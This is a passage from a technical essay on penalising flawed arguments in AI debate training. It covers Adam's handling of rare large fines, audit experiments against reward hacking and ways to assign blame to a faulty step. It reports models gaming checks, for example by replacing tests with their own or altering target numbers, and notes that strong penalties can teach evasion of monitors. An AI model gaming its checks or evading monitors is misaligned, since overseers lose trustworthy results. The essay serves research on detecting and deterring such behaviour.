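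α(1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂) ≈ 3.2α

On each following step, m shrinks by about 10%, while v barely changes. The total movement is about 32α, whether the fine was 200 or a million.

Kingma and Ba give 3.2α as an upper bound on any step at these settings, but the bound holds only for an isolated gradient. *Adam on Local Time* (Ellis, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) analyses a gradient that suddenly becomes k times as large and stays that way. For large k, its formula gives a first step of about 3.2α, then steps of up to about 6.6α before they settle back to α. This matters for PPO because it takes several steps on each batch, so the same penalty may affect several steps in a row.

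Ellis and colleagues reset Adam's step counter whenever PPO collects a new batch. The reset strengthens the start-of-training correction and brings the first step after a very large jump in the gradient back to about α. It improved PPO's performance on Atari games and on Craftax, a survival game. But a trainer who relies on large penalties would lose about two-thirds of the first step that a penalty produces.

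### Two penalties with the same average

The next figures are original calculations from Adam's update rule, not experimental results. A parameter receives a gradient of 1 toward flawed arguments at every ordinary step and an occasional penalty spike in the opposite direction. Each spike's size is twice the number of steps between spikes, so the penalty outweighs the ordinary gradient by 2 to 1 on average. The table shows how far the ordinary gradient and the penalty each move the parameter between one spike and the next.

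| Penalty spike | Penalty, β₂ = 0.999 | Ordinary gradient, β₂ = 0.999 | Penalty, β₂ = 0.95 | Ordinary gradient, β₂ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200, every 100 steps | 9.8α | 4.9α | 5.8α | 10α |
| 2,000, every 1,000 steps | 25α | 16α | 5.8α | about 790α |
| 20,000, every 10,000 steps | 32α | 463α | 5.8α | about 9,700α |

At the default settings, a spike of 200 every 100 steps keeps its 2-to-1 advantage. The average v doesn't fall far between spikes, so Adam divides the penalty and the ordinary gradient by nearly the same number, about 20. This slows all learning. Without the spikes, the ordinary gradient would move the parameter by 100α every 100 steps instead of 4.9α.

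A spike of 20,000 every 10,000 steps has the same average, but it moves the parameter much less than the ordinary gradient does. Right after the spike, √v is about 632, so the ordinary gradient hardly moves the parameter. √v then decays to about 4 by the next spike, and the ordinary gradient produces most of its movement late in the interval, when Adam divides it by a small number. Adam always divides the penalty by a large number, because the penalty itself has just increased v. The two movements are equal when spikes come about 2,500 steps apart. When spikes are further apart, a larger penalty can't help, because its effect has already reached the limit of 32α.

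Developers of large language models often use a shorter average. *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-3, Llama and DeepSeek among the models trained with β₂ set to 0.95. The average v then covers only about 20 steps, and the ordinary gradients between spikes outweigh even a spike of 200 every 100 steps. The break-even interval falls to between 65 and 70 steps.

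This would keep the debater's flaw rate from falling below a certain level, because fines become rarer as flaws do. If the severe scheme's fines came at regular intervals, with batches of 512 debates and one step per batch, that level would be about 0.3% with β₂ = 0.95 and about 0.008% with β₂ = 0.999. It would be somewhat higher if fines arrived at random, because long gaps between fines would increase the ordinary gradient's effect more than short gaps would reduce it.

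### How far the calculation applies

Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, found the same weakness in a small experiment. The gradient was 1,010 once in every 101 steps and −10 otherwise, with β₂ at 0.99, and the parameter could move between −1 and 1. The large gradients add up to about 1% more in magnitude than the ordinary ones, so the best value is −1, but Adam ended at +1, the worst value available. It also ended there when the large gradients came at random. But their margin was much narrower than 2 to 1, so a small distortion was enough to reverse the result.

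They also proved that for any fixed settings with β₁ below √β₂, including the usual ones, Adam fails on some problem. Zhang and colleagues reply that a developer knows the problem before choosing the settings. They proved that for a given problem, Adam converges, at least to the neighbourhood of a solution, if β₂ is above some threshold, and can diverge if β₂ is below it. The threshold rises as batches get smaller. They cite experiments with a language model of 1.2 billion parameters in which the best β₂ was 0.999 with batches of 64 and 0.95 with batches of 2,048 or more. The two results are consistent, and both suggest that a trainer who uses rare fines should raise β₂ until v averages over enough steps to span the gap between fines.

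Reddi and colleagues proposed another fix, *AMSGrad*, which divides by the square root of the largest v so far instead of the current v. With a penalty of 20,000 every 10,000 steps, the penalty would then move the parameter by about 32α and the ordinary gradient by about 16α, which restores the ratio of 2 to 1. But the divisor would stay at 632 or more for the rest of training, so a single penalty would permanently slow down every parameter it strongly affects.

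The calculation is too pessimistic about Adam because it leaves out ordinary noise, which keeps v from falling so far between spikes. Zhou and colleagues measured how the two averages relate in several language models, including one being trained from human feedback. The distribution was close to what noise with an average of zero would produce, so a typical parameter's average gradient is probably small next to its noise. If the noise is 30 times the ordinary gradient and β₂ is 0.95, the spike of 200 every 100 steps moves the parameter by about 4.3α and the ordinary gradient moves it by 2.9α. The penalty again has the larger effect, though the ratio is smaller than the original 2 to 1. For the spike of 20,000 at the default β₂, noise of 100 times the ordinary gradient still isn't enough for the penalty to have the larger effect, but noise of 1,000 times is.

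Developers usually clip the gradient before passing it to Adam, with good reason. In *Clipping Improves Adam-Norm and AdaGrad-Norm when the Noise Is Heavy-Tailed*, Chezhegov, Klyukin and colleagues (2024) constructed problems on which Adam alone needs far more steps to succeed reliably, even though the noise has finite variance. They proved that clipping fixes this in a version of Adam that uses one v for all parameters. Clipping also improved ordinary Adam when they fine-tuned a small language model on tasks with heavy-tailed noise.

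For a rare fine, combining clipping with Adam removes the protection that frequent spikes would otherwise have. If the spike of 200 occurs every 100 steps at the default settings, and clipping cuts it to twice the ordinary gradient, Adam's average v stays close to 1 and learning no longer slows down. But over each 100 steps, the penalty moves the parameter by only about 2α, while the ordinary gradient moves it by about 98α toward flawed arguments.

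## Do frequent small fines work better than rare large ones in experiments?

Sampling noise, normalization, clipping and Adam can all weaken a rare, large fine more than a frequent, small one with the same average, but theories about strategic agents predict that the two are interchangeable. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) proves that when the penalty rises, the auditor can cut the audit probability in proportion and keep the same equilibria. The deterrence margin of Agarwal and colleagues implies the same trade-off.

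### An experiment with a fixed expected fine

Wang and colleagues tested this directly in their work on "rent-seeking" language models. They trained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters to answer single requests from users. Its ordinary reward came from a *proxy*, a small reward model trained on 3,000 comparisons between answers. They measured true quality with a *gold reward*, the average score from two larger reward models. An answer's *rent* is the amount by which its proxy reward exceeds its gold reward, measured in standard deviations.

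Training used RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), a policy-gradient method that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. Each of the 600 steps used 64 prompts with 8 answers each. KL regularization was weak. The trainer did not divide by the standard deviation, so normalization could not shrink the fines.

An answer that escaped the audit earned the proxy reward. An audited answer earned

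gold reward − F · max(0, rent − τ)

where τ is a tolerance that only a tenth of answers exceeded before this training, and F is the fine per unit of rent above it. The researchers kept the audit probability times F at 1. They chose that value after short pilot runs, in which an expected fine of 0.1 closed only 17% of the gap in rent between training without audits and training on the gold reward alone, while a fine of 1 closed 44%.

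The audits fed the gold reward into training, so it was no longer a neutral measure of success. The researchers' main measure was instead a win rate, which is how often two judge models from another family rated the final model's answer above the one it gave before reinforcement learning. The table also gives the *capture index*, the share of the gain in proxy reward that had no matching gain in gold reward.

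| Audit probability | F | Win rate | Capture index | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.666 | 0.41 | 1.67 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 0.672 | 0.20 | 1.72 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.709 | 0.21 | 1.71 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.714 | 0.11 | 1.90 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.680 | 0.37 | 1.73 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.757 | −0.26 | 2.24 |

The last row averages two runs, and the other rows average three. Among the three conditions with the same expected fine, the win rate rose by 0.039 for each tenfold increase in audit probability, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.065. Before the experiment, the researchers had decided to count an interval above zero as evidence that certainty matters more than severity. The slope was nearly the same with each judge model alone.

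Rare, severe audits led to a win rate only slightly higher than with no audits. The reason for using them is to save audits, but they weren't especially effective per audit either. Over a whole run, the trainer made about 6,100 audits at the 2% rate, 15,400 at 5% and 61,400 at 20%. The win rate rose by about 0.001 per thousand audits at 2%, 0.003 at 5% and 0.001 at 20%.

The rare fines reduced the behaviour they punished. With 2% of answers audited, the capture index was half its value without audits, and about the same as at 5%. The model collected less undeserved reward, but the judges hardly preferred its answers. Wang and colleagues attribute part of this to noise, because a few fined answers dominated each update. If a tenth of answers exceed the tolerance, about 36% of batches contain no fine at a 2% audit rate, compared with about 8% at 5% and almost none at 20%.

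Nearly all of the rise in win rate came between 2% and 5%. The gold reward and the capture index hardly changed over that range, so the evidence for that increase comes only from the judge models. It also depends on three runs at 5% whose win rates had a standard deviation of 0.019, about half the size of the increase.

### Fines or better rewards?

More frequent audits also replace more of the proxy's scores with correct ones. Averaged over the audit draw, the reward for an answer is

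proxy reward − p · rent − pF · max(0, rent − τ)

The last term is the same in all three conditions, but the middle term grows with p. For an answer below the tolerance, the middle term is the only penalty on rent, and it is ten times as strong at 20% as at 2%. The three conditions therefore differ in average reward, unlike the severe and mild schemes in the running example.

To check how much this mattered, the researchers audited 5% of answers without any fine, a condition they call a "back tax". The win rate was 0.680, which is 0.014 higher than with no audits. With the fine, the same audit rate gave a gain of 0.043. They concluded that deterrence causes most of the effect, which is reasonable at 5%, where the correct rewards account for about a third of the gain. The correct rewards also can't explain the 0.037 increase in win rate between the 2% and 5% audit rates, because they add only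 0.014 at 5%.

The researchers did not run the check at 20%, where the trainer corrects four times as many rewards as at 5%. Replacing every reward with the gold one raised the win rate by 0.091. Interpolating between this result and the one at 5% suggests that correct rewards alone would add 0.026 at 20% if the effect grows linearly with the audit probability, or 0.050 if it grows linearly with the logarithm of that probability. The total gain at 20% was 0.048, so correct rewards could account for anywhere from about half to all of it.

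### Random and targeted audits

A trainer could also choose which answers to audit. Wang and colleagues tested this by auditing every answer that got a much higher score from the proxy than from a second proxy from a different model family. They set the threshold for this gap to select 5% of answers at the start and used a fine of 20. The win rate was 0.731, compared with 0.709 for random audits at 5%, but the interval for the difference included zero (−0.010 to 0.053).

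The two proxies disagreed more as training went on, so the targeted rule ended up auditing 8.2% of answers. Per thousand audits, the two methods raised the win rate by almost the same amount, 0.0026 for targeted audits and 0.0028 for random ones. Random auditing makes the number of audits predictable and has no threshold that a policy could learn to stay below. There was a small excess of answers just below the targeted threshold, but the interval for the difference from random audits included zero.

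Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, found a large advantage for targeting. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems, using GRPO with the usual division by the standard deviation. The model could pass a quick check by replacing the tests with its own. At the start, 24% of its answers were *hacks*, which passed this way but failed the real tests. An audit ran the real tests on an accepted answer. The reward was 3.5 for an uncaught hack, 0.5 for an ordinary failure and −2.5 for a caught hack.

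When a third of the accepted answers could be audited, choosing them at random left hacks in 46% to 56% of answers after 40 steps, about as many as with no audits. Auditing whole groups in random order left hacks in 36% to 52%. Starting with the groups in which the fewest answers had passed nearly eliminated hacking within about ten steps in all three runs. This order also took about half as many audits, because the budget shrank as hacks disappeared.

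The order matters because GRPO scores each answer against its group. In a group of 16, a hack's advantage is +3.75 if it is the only accepted answer, but only +0.25 if 15 answers are accepted. Auditing the first group therefore reverses a much stronger push toward hacking. RLOO without division by the group's standard deviation magnifies rare successes less, which may be one reason targeting mattered less in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. The two targeting rules also differ, so the results don't conflict directly.

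### Penalty size and audit rate under normalization

Li and colleagues also varied the penalty and the audit budget in their programming task, always starting the audits with the groups that had the fewest accepted answers. The table's "average loss" is the audit budget multiplied by the reward a hack loses when an audit catches it. This only roughly measures the expected fine, because some hacks are more likely to be audited than others.

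| Share of accepted answers audited | Reward after being caught | Average loss | Hacks in the last ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | −0.25 | 1.2 | Under 2% |
| 33% | −2.5 | 2.0 | At most 0.2% |
| 20% | −2.5 | 1.2 | 0.1% and 0.3% |
| 10% | −2.5 | 0.6 | 40% and 45% |
| 10% | −11.5 | 1.5 | 8%, and rising |

The heavy penalty at 10% had a larger average loss than the lighter one at 20%, but hacks fell to 2% of answers only temporarily, about halfway through the run, and climbed to 10% by the end. When the researchers continued training with a fresh optimizer, the rate reached 45% within ten steps. The heavy penalty and the lightest one had only one run each, but the results fit the earlier calculation that normalization removes most of a penalty's size and leaves its frequency.

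Two further runs support that explanation. In the first, the researchers kept the 10% budget and the penalty of −2.5 but multiplied the change in the audited groups' advantages by 3.1 after normalization, and hacks fell to 0.04%. In the second, they divided that change by the audit probability, and hacks fell to 0.8%. Rare audits with a strong penalty can therefore suppress hacking if the trainer adds the extra strength after normalization, which would otherwise remove it.

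Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) reached a similar theoretical conclusion in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. They proved that a correction based on audits lowers the probability of accepted errors if it outweighs the ordinary reward's pressure toward them. Partial audits were enough in their experiments, which included a language model. But their theory assumes exact gradients, so it leaves out the noise that makes rare audits different from frequent ones.

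### The same average penalty, with and without noise

A second task from Li and colleagues isolates that noise better. A 3-billion-parameter model solved arithmetic puzzles and could hack them by changing the target number. In the full audit, the trainer checked every accepted answer and gave each hack a reward of −0.8. In the rare version, it checked a random 28% of accepted answers and gave each hack it caught −5.94. Hacks it didn't check earned 1.2, so the average reward for a hack was −0.8 in both versions.

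Rare large fines left hacks in 19% of answers in the one run that divided by the standard deviation, but brought them below 1% in all three runs that didn't. Li and colleagues proved that, without the division, rare large fines and frequent small ones give the same average gradient for a fixed policy.

On new puzzles, models trained with the rare version still scored 6 to 12 percentage points lower than models trained with targeted audits at the same budget. Fully audited models scored within about two points of the targeted ones. Answers that hit the length limit caused part of the gap, but 4.5 to 5.9 points remained among answers that could be scored. The division does not explain the gap, because targeted audits did even better without it.

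As in Wang and colleagues' experiment at the 2% audit rate, the larger, rarer penalty reduced the bad behaviour but left a worse model than more certain penalties did. The number of audits doesn't fully explain the result here, because the targeted method used about as many as the rare version and only 28% as many as the full audit, though its average gradient was biased in exchange for less noise.

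### Penalties from an imperfect monitor

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) penalized hacks in a version of the same programming task. They trained Qwen3-4B with normalized GRPO for 400 steps and ran every setting with ten seeds. A *monitor*, either another language model or a small classifier that reads the trained model's internal activity, examined every answer and could miss hacks or flag legitimate answers. The penalty was 0.5, 1 or 2 times the reward for a correct solution, which was 3. The researchers also varied how readily the monitor flagged an answer.

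They measured the strength of the monitor's signal by dividing the average penalty by the rest of the reward during the first 20 steps, before hacking emerged. Stronger signals were associated with fewer runs ending in hacking or useless answers (correlation −0.65). Light, infrequent penalties did not reduce hacking.

The average penalty combines size and frequency, so this correlation can't separate their effects. It supports the simpler claim that the expected penalty has to be large enough. The next table uses the researchers' own method to compare average rewards at several classifier settings. An honest attempt solves the problem about 35% of the time, and code that runs earns another 0.5. The detection rates come from tests on hacks outside the training problems.

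| Penalty | Hacks flagged | Other answers flagged | Average reward, hack | Average reward, honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13% | 0.8% | 3.11 | 1.53 |
| 1.5 | 51% | 9.6% | 2.74 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 88% | 39.7% | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 51% | 9.6% | 0.44 | 0.97 |

Hacking has a higher expected reward than honest work in every row except the last. The light, infrequent penalties in the first two rows would fail to deter hacking even with exact gradients, so their failure is no evidence against Becker's argument. Testing that argument would require settings with the same expected penalty, such as a penalty of 3 and a penalty of 6 with half the detection rate.

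Heavy penalties also caused problems. When the penalty was proportional to the classifier's score and had the highest weight, 40% of runs collapsed into incorrect answers. Strong penalties can also teach a model to evade the monitor instead of giving up the behaviour. Simulated monitors that made random mistakes did at least as well as real ones of similar accuracy, which is encouraging for random audits by reliable experts.

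### How close these tests come to an audited debate

All of these experiments used single-turn answers and models with at most 4 billion parameters, and most comparisons had one to three runs. The auditors could recognise the fault reliably, or at least the researchers treated their verdicts as correct, but even an expert may miss the flaw in an obfuscated argument.

The penalties were also more frequent than in the severe scheme. At the 2% rate, Wang and colleagues audited about ten answers in every batch of 512, twice as many as the severe scheme would. Even if only a tenth of answers exceeded the tolerance, most batches would include a fine. In the earlier calculation for Adam, the ordinary gradient outweighed the fines only when they came at least 65 steps apart, so an experiment with fines every step or two can't test that effect.

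None of the experiments varied gradient clipping, ratio clipping or the optimizer's settings while holding the expected fine fixed. They provide some evidence about sampling noise and stronger evidence about normalization, but the other mechanisms remain untested with rare audits.

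## Which step of a long argument should take the penalty?

All of those experiments penalized single answers, but a debate may run to 20 turns and contain one false claim. By default, every turn takes the full penalty, because the trainer multiplies the score function of each choice in the episode by the same advantage. *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that GRPO treats all steps of a failed run alike, even though some may have been good. If only turn 7 contains a false claim, a penalty of 200 discourages the 19 sound turns as strongly as it discourages turn 7.

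*Credit assignment* means working out which steps of an episode caused its reward or penalty. A trainer can rely on averaging over many episodes to do this, or try to put the penalty on the step that caused it.

### When the blame averages out

Suppose the debater opens with one of two equally sound definitions, each half of the time, and 10% of its arguments turn out to be flawed whichever one it used. In the long run, both openings are followed by the same number of penalties, so the penalties' effects on the choice of opening cancel. Likewise, once a false claim is in the text, every continuation that leaves it there has the same expected penalty, so on average training doesn't favour any of them.

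The random pushes on choices between sound moves don't cancel within a single batch, and large penalties make these pushes larger. We can model each such choice with its own logistic parameter, as in the one-parameter example. In a batch of 512 debates, the random push on one choice has a standard deviation of 0.14 under the severe scheme and 0.015 under the mild one. The true gradient against the flaw is 0.09 under both. If each of the 19 sound turns contains one such choice, and the choices are independent, the combined random push has a typical length of 0.61 under the severe scheme and 0.07 under the mild one.

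This noise grows in proportion to the fine when the audit probability is fixed, and roughly with the square root of the fine when the expected fine is fixed. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) cautions that no fixed rule relates the noise to the argument's length, because the noise also depends on the baseline and on how the choices are correlated.

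Averaging over larger batches doesn't remove the penalty on a habit that leads to flaws. Suppose half of the debater's arguments are long, and that 18% of the long ones and 2% of the short ones are flawed. Long arguments then earn 0.16 less reward on average, which gives a gradient of −0.04 against length, about half as strong as the gradient against the flaws themselves. Writing less does raise expected reward, since this debater makes fewer mistakes in short arguments. But the debater may stop writing long arguments before it has learned to write them without flaws.

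### Discounting and critics

The simplest way to treat steps differently is to *discount*, which means shrinking the final reward by a constant factor for every turn between it and the step. With a factor of 0.95, a penalty of 200 at the end of a 20-turn argument counts as 200 for turn 20, 103 for turn 7 and 75 for turn 1. This makes sense if late steps usually matter most, but an argument can also fail because of its first definition.

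A critic can do better if its predictions change at the right moment. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, train one that predicts the final reward before every turn and before every token. For turn k, with reward r and prediction V, they compute

δₖ = rₖ + γVₖ₊₁ − Vₖ

Aₖ = δₖ + γλAₖ₊₁

The first line measures the surprise at turn k, and the second passes later surprises back to earlier turns, multiplying them by γλ at each step. The turn's advantage sets the average credit for its tokens, and the token predictions then shift credit between those tokens without changing the average. A model with 7 billion parameters trained this way completed 95.5% of the household tasks in ALFWorld and 76.0% of the purchases in WebShop, a simulated shopping site. It did better than every method in the comparison, including ones that used only turns or only tokens.

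Those tasks have no random audits. Chen and colleagues set both γ and λ to 0.95 for turns, so a surprise at turn 20 reaches turn 7 at about 26% of its size. Since no critic can predict the audit draw, a fine of 200 produces a surprise of about −198 at the closing turn, of which the flawed turn, turn 7, receives about −52. If the critic recognises flawed arguments, its prediction drops at turn 7, and that drop still counts against the false claim. If it doesn't, the average push against the claim shrinks to about a quarter.

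Other methods avoid a critic by comparing steps taken in similar situations. GiGPO groups steps from different attempts at a task that reached exactly the same state. Fang and colleagues compare each step with those from all the other attempts, giving more weight to steps whose situations are worded similarly. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a household game, GRPO reached 70.3%, GiGPO 85.2% and their method 90.6%. Many attempts at the game pass through the same room with the same objects, but two long arguments almost never reach the same state. Similar wording is also a poor guide to whether two arguments are in similar states, because a proof with one wrong sign looks nearly identical to the correct one.

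### Restarting the argument from a given step

A more direct test is to go back to a step and let the policy continue from there several times. The average reward of these continuations estimates how good the argument was at that point, and comparing the averages before and after a step shows how much the step helped or hurt. VinePPO, one of the methods that Zhang describes, replaces PPO's critic with these averages.

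Each continuation needs a reliable score, which a debate trainer lacks. With ten continuations from the start and ten more after each of 20 turns, the trainer would have to audit 210 arguments to assign one penalty to a turn. A binary search would need about 50 audits, provided that nearly all continuations started before the flaw are sound and all those started after it are flawed. The severe scheme uses as many audits on 5,000 debates. The trainer could use the judge's scores instead, but the flawed argument had already persuaded the judge.

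Some methods avoid restarting the argument by asking a language model what would have happened without a certain step. Zhang argues that the answer is only the model's opinion until someone checks it against real restarts. A written record may not be enough to tell whether a step helped or hurt. In Zhang's proof, a hidden coin toss determines the action and the recorded reward is always 1, so the record doesn't show what the other action would have earned. A debate written without tools has little hidden state, so restarting it is a fair test of a step's effect, though it takes a lot of compute.

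### Dividing the final reward among the steps

*Return redistribution* uses the actual episode instead of new continuations. RUDDER, its classic form, trains a network to predict the final reward from the part of the episode seen so far, then credits each step with the change it makes to the prediction.

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, do this without training a predictor. They work with agents that search for the answer to a question, and measure how well a frozen copy of the original model could guess the right answer from the text so far. If d is the average negative log probability of the answer's tokens, plus a small constant, then a search step that changes d from dₖ to dₖ₊₁ earns

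log(dₖ / dₖ₊₁)

Halving the remaining gap d earns a credit of 0.69, whether d falls from 4 to 2 or from 0.2 to 0.1. A step that moves away from the answer earns negative credit. The credits add up to log(d₀/d_T), which depends only on the first and last values of d, so an agent gains nothing by padding its search with useless steps. In the reported runs, this holds only approximately, because each step also received part of the credit for the next few. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of hard search questions, training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 7.2 to 35.6 and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 8.4 to 42.6. These comparisons are with the untrained models, and training on the final answer alone would probably have produced some of the gain.

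For a debate, the trainer would need the right answer, which an audit may provide. But TRACE gives credit to the steps that change the frozen model's guess. In a persuasive argument for a wrong conclusion, the false claim may appear at turn 7 while the model's guess changes only at turn 15. Turn 15 would then receive most of the penalty.

### Scoring every step

A *process reward model* is a network trained to score individual steps. Developers often label its training data cheaply by running continuations from each step of a mathematical solution and counting how many reach the known answer. The trainer then has to combine the step scores. If 19 turns score 0.9 and one turn with a false claim scores 0.1, the average is 0.86, which hides the flaw. PURE, another method in Zhang's survey, uses the lowest score among the remaining turns, which is 0.1 until the debater has made the false claim.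 This suits arguments well because a single false step can ruin a proof.

A language model can also judge each turn. Zhang reports that one such method, TARL, raised the pass rate of tool-using agents by more than 6%. In *My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the policy diagnoses its own finished attempts. Each diagnosis must name a type of error and a step, and software discards it if it doesn't quote that step exactly. The method uses past successes and failures to estimate how strongly each type of error is associated with failure, then divides a limited penalty among the diagnosed steps in proportion to these estimates.

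To check where the penalties fell, they had another language model read 300 failed ALFWorld attempts and mark the *decisive error* in each, the earliest step whose correction would most likely have led to success. The most heavily penalized step was the marked one in 82 cases with FAULT and 21 with GiGPO. Mean reciprocal rank gives partial credit for near misses, scoring 1 if the marked step has the largest penalty, ½ if it has the second largest, and so on. Allowing for an error of one step, FAULT scored 0.494, GiGPO 0.303 and a random order 0.266. GRPO was close to random. On a scale where 1 means the penalty is spread evenly across steps and 0 means it all falls on one step, GRPO scored 0.91 and FAULT 0.29.

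FAULT placed its largest penalty on a step other than the marked one in 73% of failures, and it still trained a better policy. Its 4-billion-parameter model completed 91.0% of unseen ALFWorld tasks. An earlier version that applied the diagnosed penalty to every step completed 77.6%, but the two runs also differed in other ways. GiGPO started from the same checkpoint is a better comparison. FAULT beat it by 10.4 points on ALFWorld, which allows 30 steps, and by 5.0 points on WebShop, which allows 15, but trailed it by 2.7 points on search questions with at most four steps. This fits the idea that placing blame well matters more in longer episodes.

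FAULT applies the final reward to every step and targets only the extra penalty, so an audit fine included in the final reward would still apply to all 20 turns. To target the fine, the trainer would have to move it into the extra penalty. FAULT also applied that penalty to about 62% of successful attempts, which is harmless when a cap keeps penalties small, but the severe scheme depends on a large penalty.

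### How accurately can models find the faulty step?

Several research groups test how well language models find the decisive error in a failed run, or the first error in a proof. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an early result from one set of runs with several agents, in which one method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time but the decisive step only 14.2% of the time. Recent scores are higher, especially with methods built for the task. The table shows how often each approach identified the exact step.

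| Task | Simple prompting | Specialised method |
|---|---|---|
| Failed agent runs (Who&When) | 15–38% | 49–53% |
| Agent runs with an inserted error (Who&When Pro) | 64–72% | 76–80% |
| Household, shopping and assistant tasks (Agent Error Bench) | 28% | 54% |
| Olympiad proofs | 72% | 81% |
| University-level proofs | 75% | 84.5% |

The first two rows come from *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Its method first maps which earlier results each step uses, then traces the failure back along those links. It beat seven other methods on both tests with each of three current language models.

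The much higher scores in the second row should be read with caution. According to *ReCast* (2026), the developers of Who&When Pro inserted one error into a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed. This makes the right answer certain, but inserted errors can leave traces. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a word-counting classifier that reads one step at a time and can't compare steps. It found 95% to 100% of the inserted errors in the two agent systems that record their reasoning. GPT-4.1, reading whole runs, found 58.8% in one of those systems. In that system, the recorded reasoning stopped right after the inserted error, and models fine-tuned on the test's labels had learned to rely on this. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, the fine-tuned models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. On another test that includes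 failures agents had produced on their own, GPT-4.1 found 54.5% of those and a word-counting classifier found 20%.

The third row comes from *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), which trained a process reward model to read the whole solution before scoring a step. Without access to the later steps, the model located the first error correctly in only 49.2% of cases. Including them cut wrong locations from 37.6% to 15.7%, largely because the model stopped mistaking useful detours for errors. An auditor should therefore read the finished argument before choosing which step to penalize, instead of scoring each turn as it arrives.

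The figures for proofs come from *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), and accepting a correct proof counts as a success. The simple method asks GPT-5.4 to find the first error. The specialised method splits the proof into small inferences and translates doubtful ones into the language of Lean, a program that checks proofs. It uses Lean's result only if the translation preserves the original meaning.

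Finding the first error is harder than judging single steps. If a checker judges each step correctly 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it judges every step of a 20-step argument correctly only 36% of the time. On *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test with open-ended mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83 at judging steps and 52 at finding the first error.

People also agree less about which step is critical when runs are long. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators marked the critical step in each failed run. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.91 for customer-service runs of about 29 steps and 0.67 for programming runs of about 120. Two experts who audit a long argument may therefore both be sure that it fails but name different steps.

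### What an audit can tell the trainer

An audit can check an argument step by step, or it can check only the conclusion, for example by running an experiment. If the conclusion is false, checking it shows that something in the argument is wrong but not where. A debater that reaches a true conclusion through a false step would pass this kind of audit. As Wang, Wu and colleagues note, proving that A implies C does not show that the intermediate steps from A to B and from B to C are correct.

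In the simplest debates, the opponent can locate the flaw without extra work. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a blog post on the theory of debate, describes a protocol in which one debater writes out every step, the other points to one it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The trainer then knows where to put the penalty. This method fails with an obfuscated argument, because neither debater knows which step is wrong. An expert then has to look for the flaw and may pick the wrong step.

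### The cost of blaming the wrong turn

Suppose every turn of a flawed argument still receives the judge's reward of 1, but only the turn that the auditor names receives the penalty. If the auditor names the wrong turn, the flawed turn escapes the penalty, just as it would if the audit missed the flaw. If the auditor names the right turn with probability a, that turn's average reward is 1 − 2a, so training discourages the flaw only if a is above one half. The table applies accuracies from the tests above to a 20-turn debate. It is only a rough guide because those tests used other tasks.

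| Where the fine falls | Average reward of the flawed turn | Sound turns hit per fine |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 turns | −1 | 19 |
| One turn, right 27% of the time (FAULT's largest penalty) | +0.45 | 0.73 |
| One turn, right 53% of the time (best on Who&When) | −0.05 | 0.47 |
| One turn, right 80% of the time (best on Who&When Pro) | −0.61 | 0.20 |
| One turn, always right | −1 | 0 |

Penalizing the whole transcript is noisy, but the penalty always reaches the flawed turn. Penalizing a single turn affects far fewer sound turns, but if that turn is often the wrong one, the flaw still raises expected reward, and larger batches can't correct that. The trainer could compensate with a larger penalty. With the right turn chosen 27% of the time and an audit probability of 1%, the penalty would have to be above about 370 instead of 100. The averages in the table are the same for the mild scheme.

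A misplaced fine does more damage when it is large. With the earlier example's learning rate of 0.05 and an update after every debate, one misplaced fine of 200 cuts the debater's probability of using a sound move from 50% to 0.7%, while a misplaced fine of 4 cuts it to 47.5%. The move earns as much as its alternative, so later rewards don't systematically push its probability back up. If the trainer fines the whole transcript, a similar drop can happen at all 19 sound turns at once.

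Unlike random mistakes, an auditor's consistent biases don't cancel out over many penalties. Suppose 10% of arguments are flawed, and the auditor is right 53% of the time and otherwise always blames the most unusual step. Under the severe scheme, including an unusual but sound step then lowers the debater's average reward by about 0.09, so the debater learns to avoid such steps.

A trainer can compromise by penalizing the named turn and every turn before it. If the flaw is at turn 7 and wrong guesses are spread evenly over the other turns, 13 of every 19 wrong guesses name a later turn, so the flawed turn is still penalized. Even at 27% accuracy, the flawed turn's average reward is then about −0.54. A trainer can also apply half of the penalty to the whole transcript and half to the named turn, which gives the flawed turn an average reward of −0.27 at the same accuracy. Both options penalize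 more sound turns than penalizing only the named turn would.

### Flaws that no single turn contains

Sometimes no single step is the right one to penalize. If each of 20 steps is 97% likely to be true, independently of the others, all of them are true only 54% of the time. Every step may be reasonable, yet the argument is flawed if it presents its conclusion as nearly certain. In another argument, step 4 may define a word in one sense and step 11 may use it in another, so that changing either step would repair the argument. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure can have several valid explanations that point to different steps.

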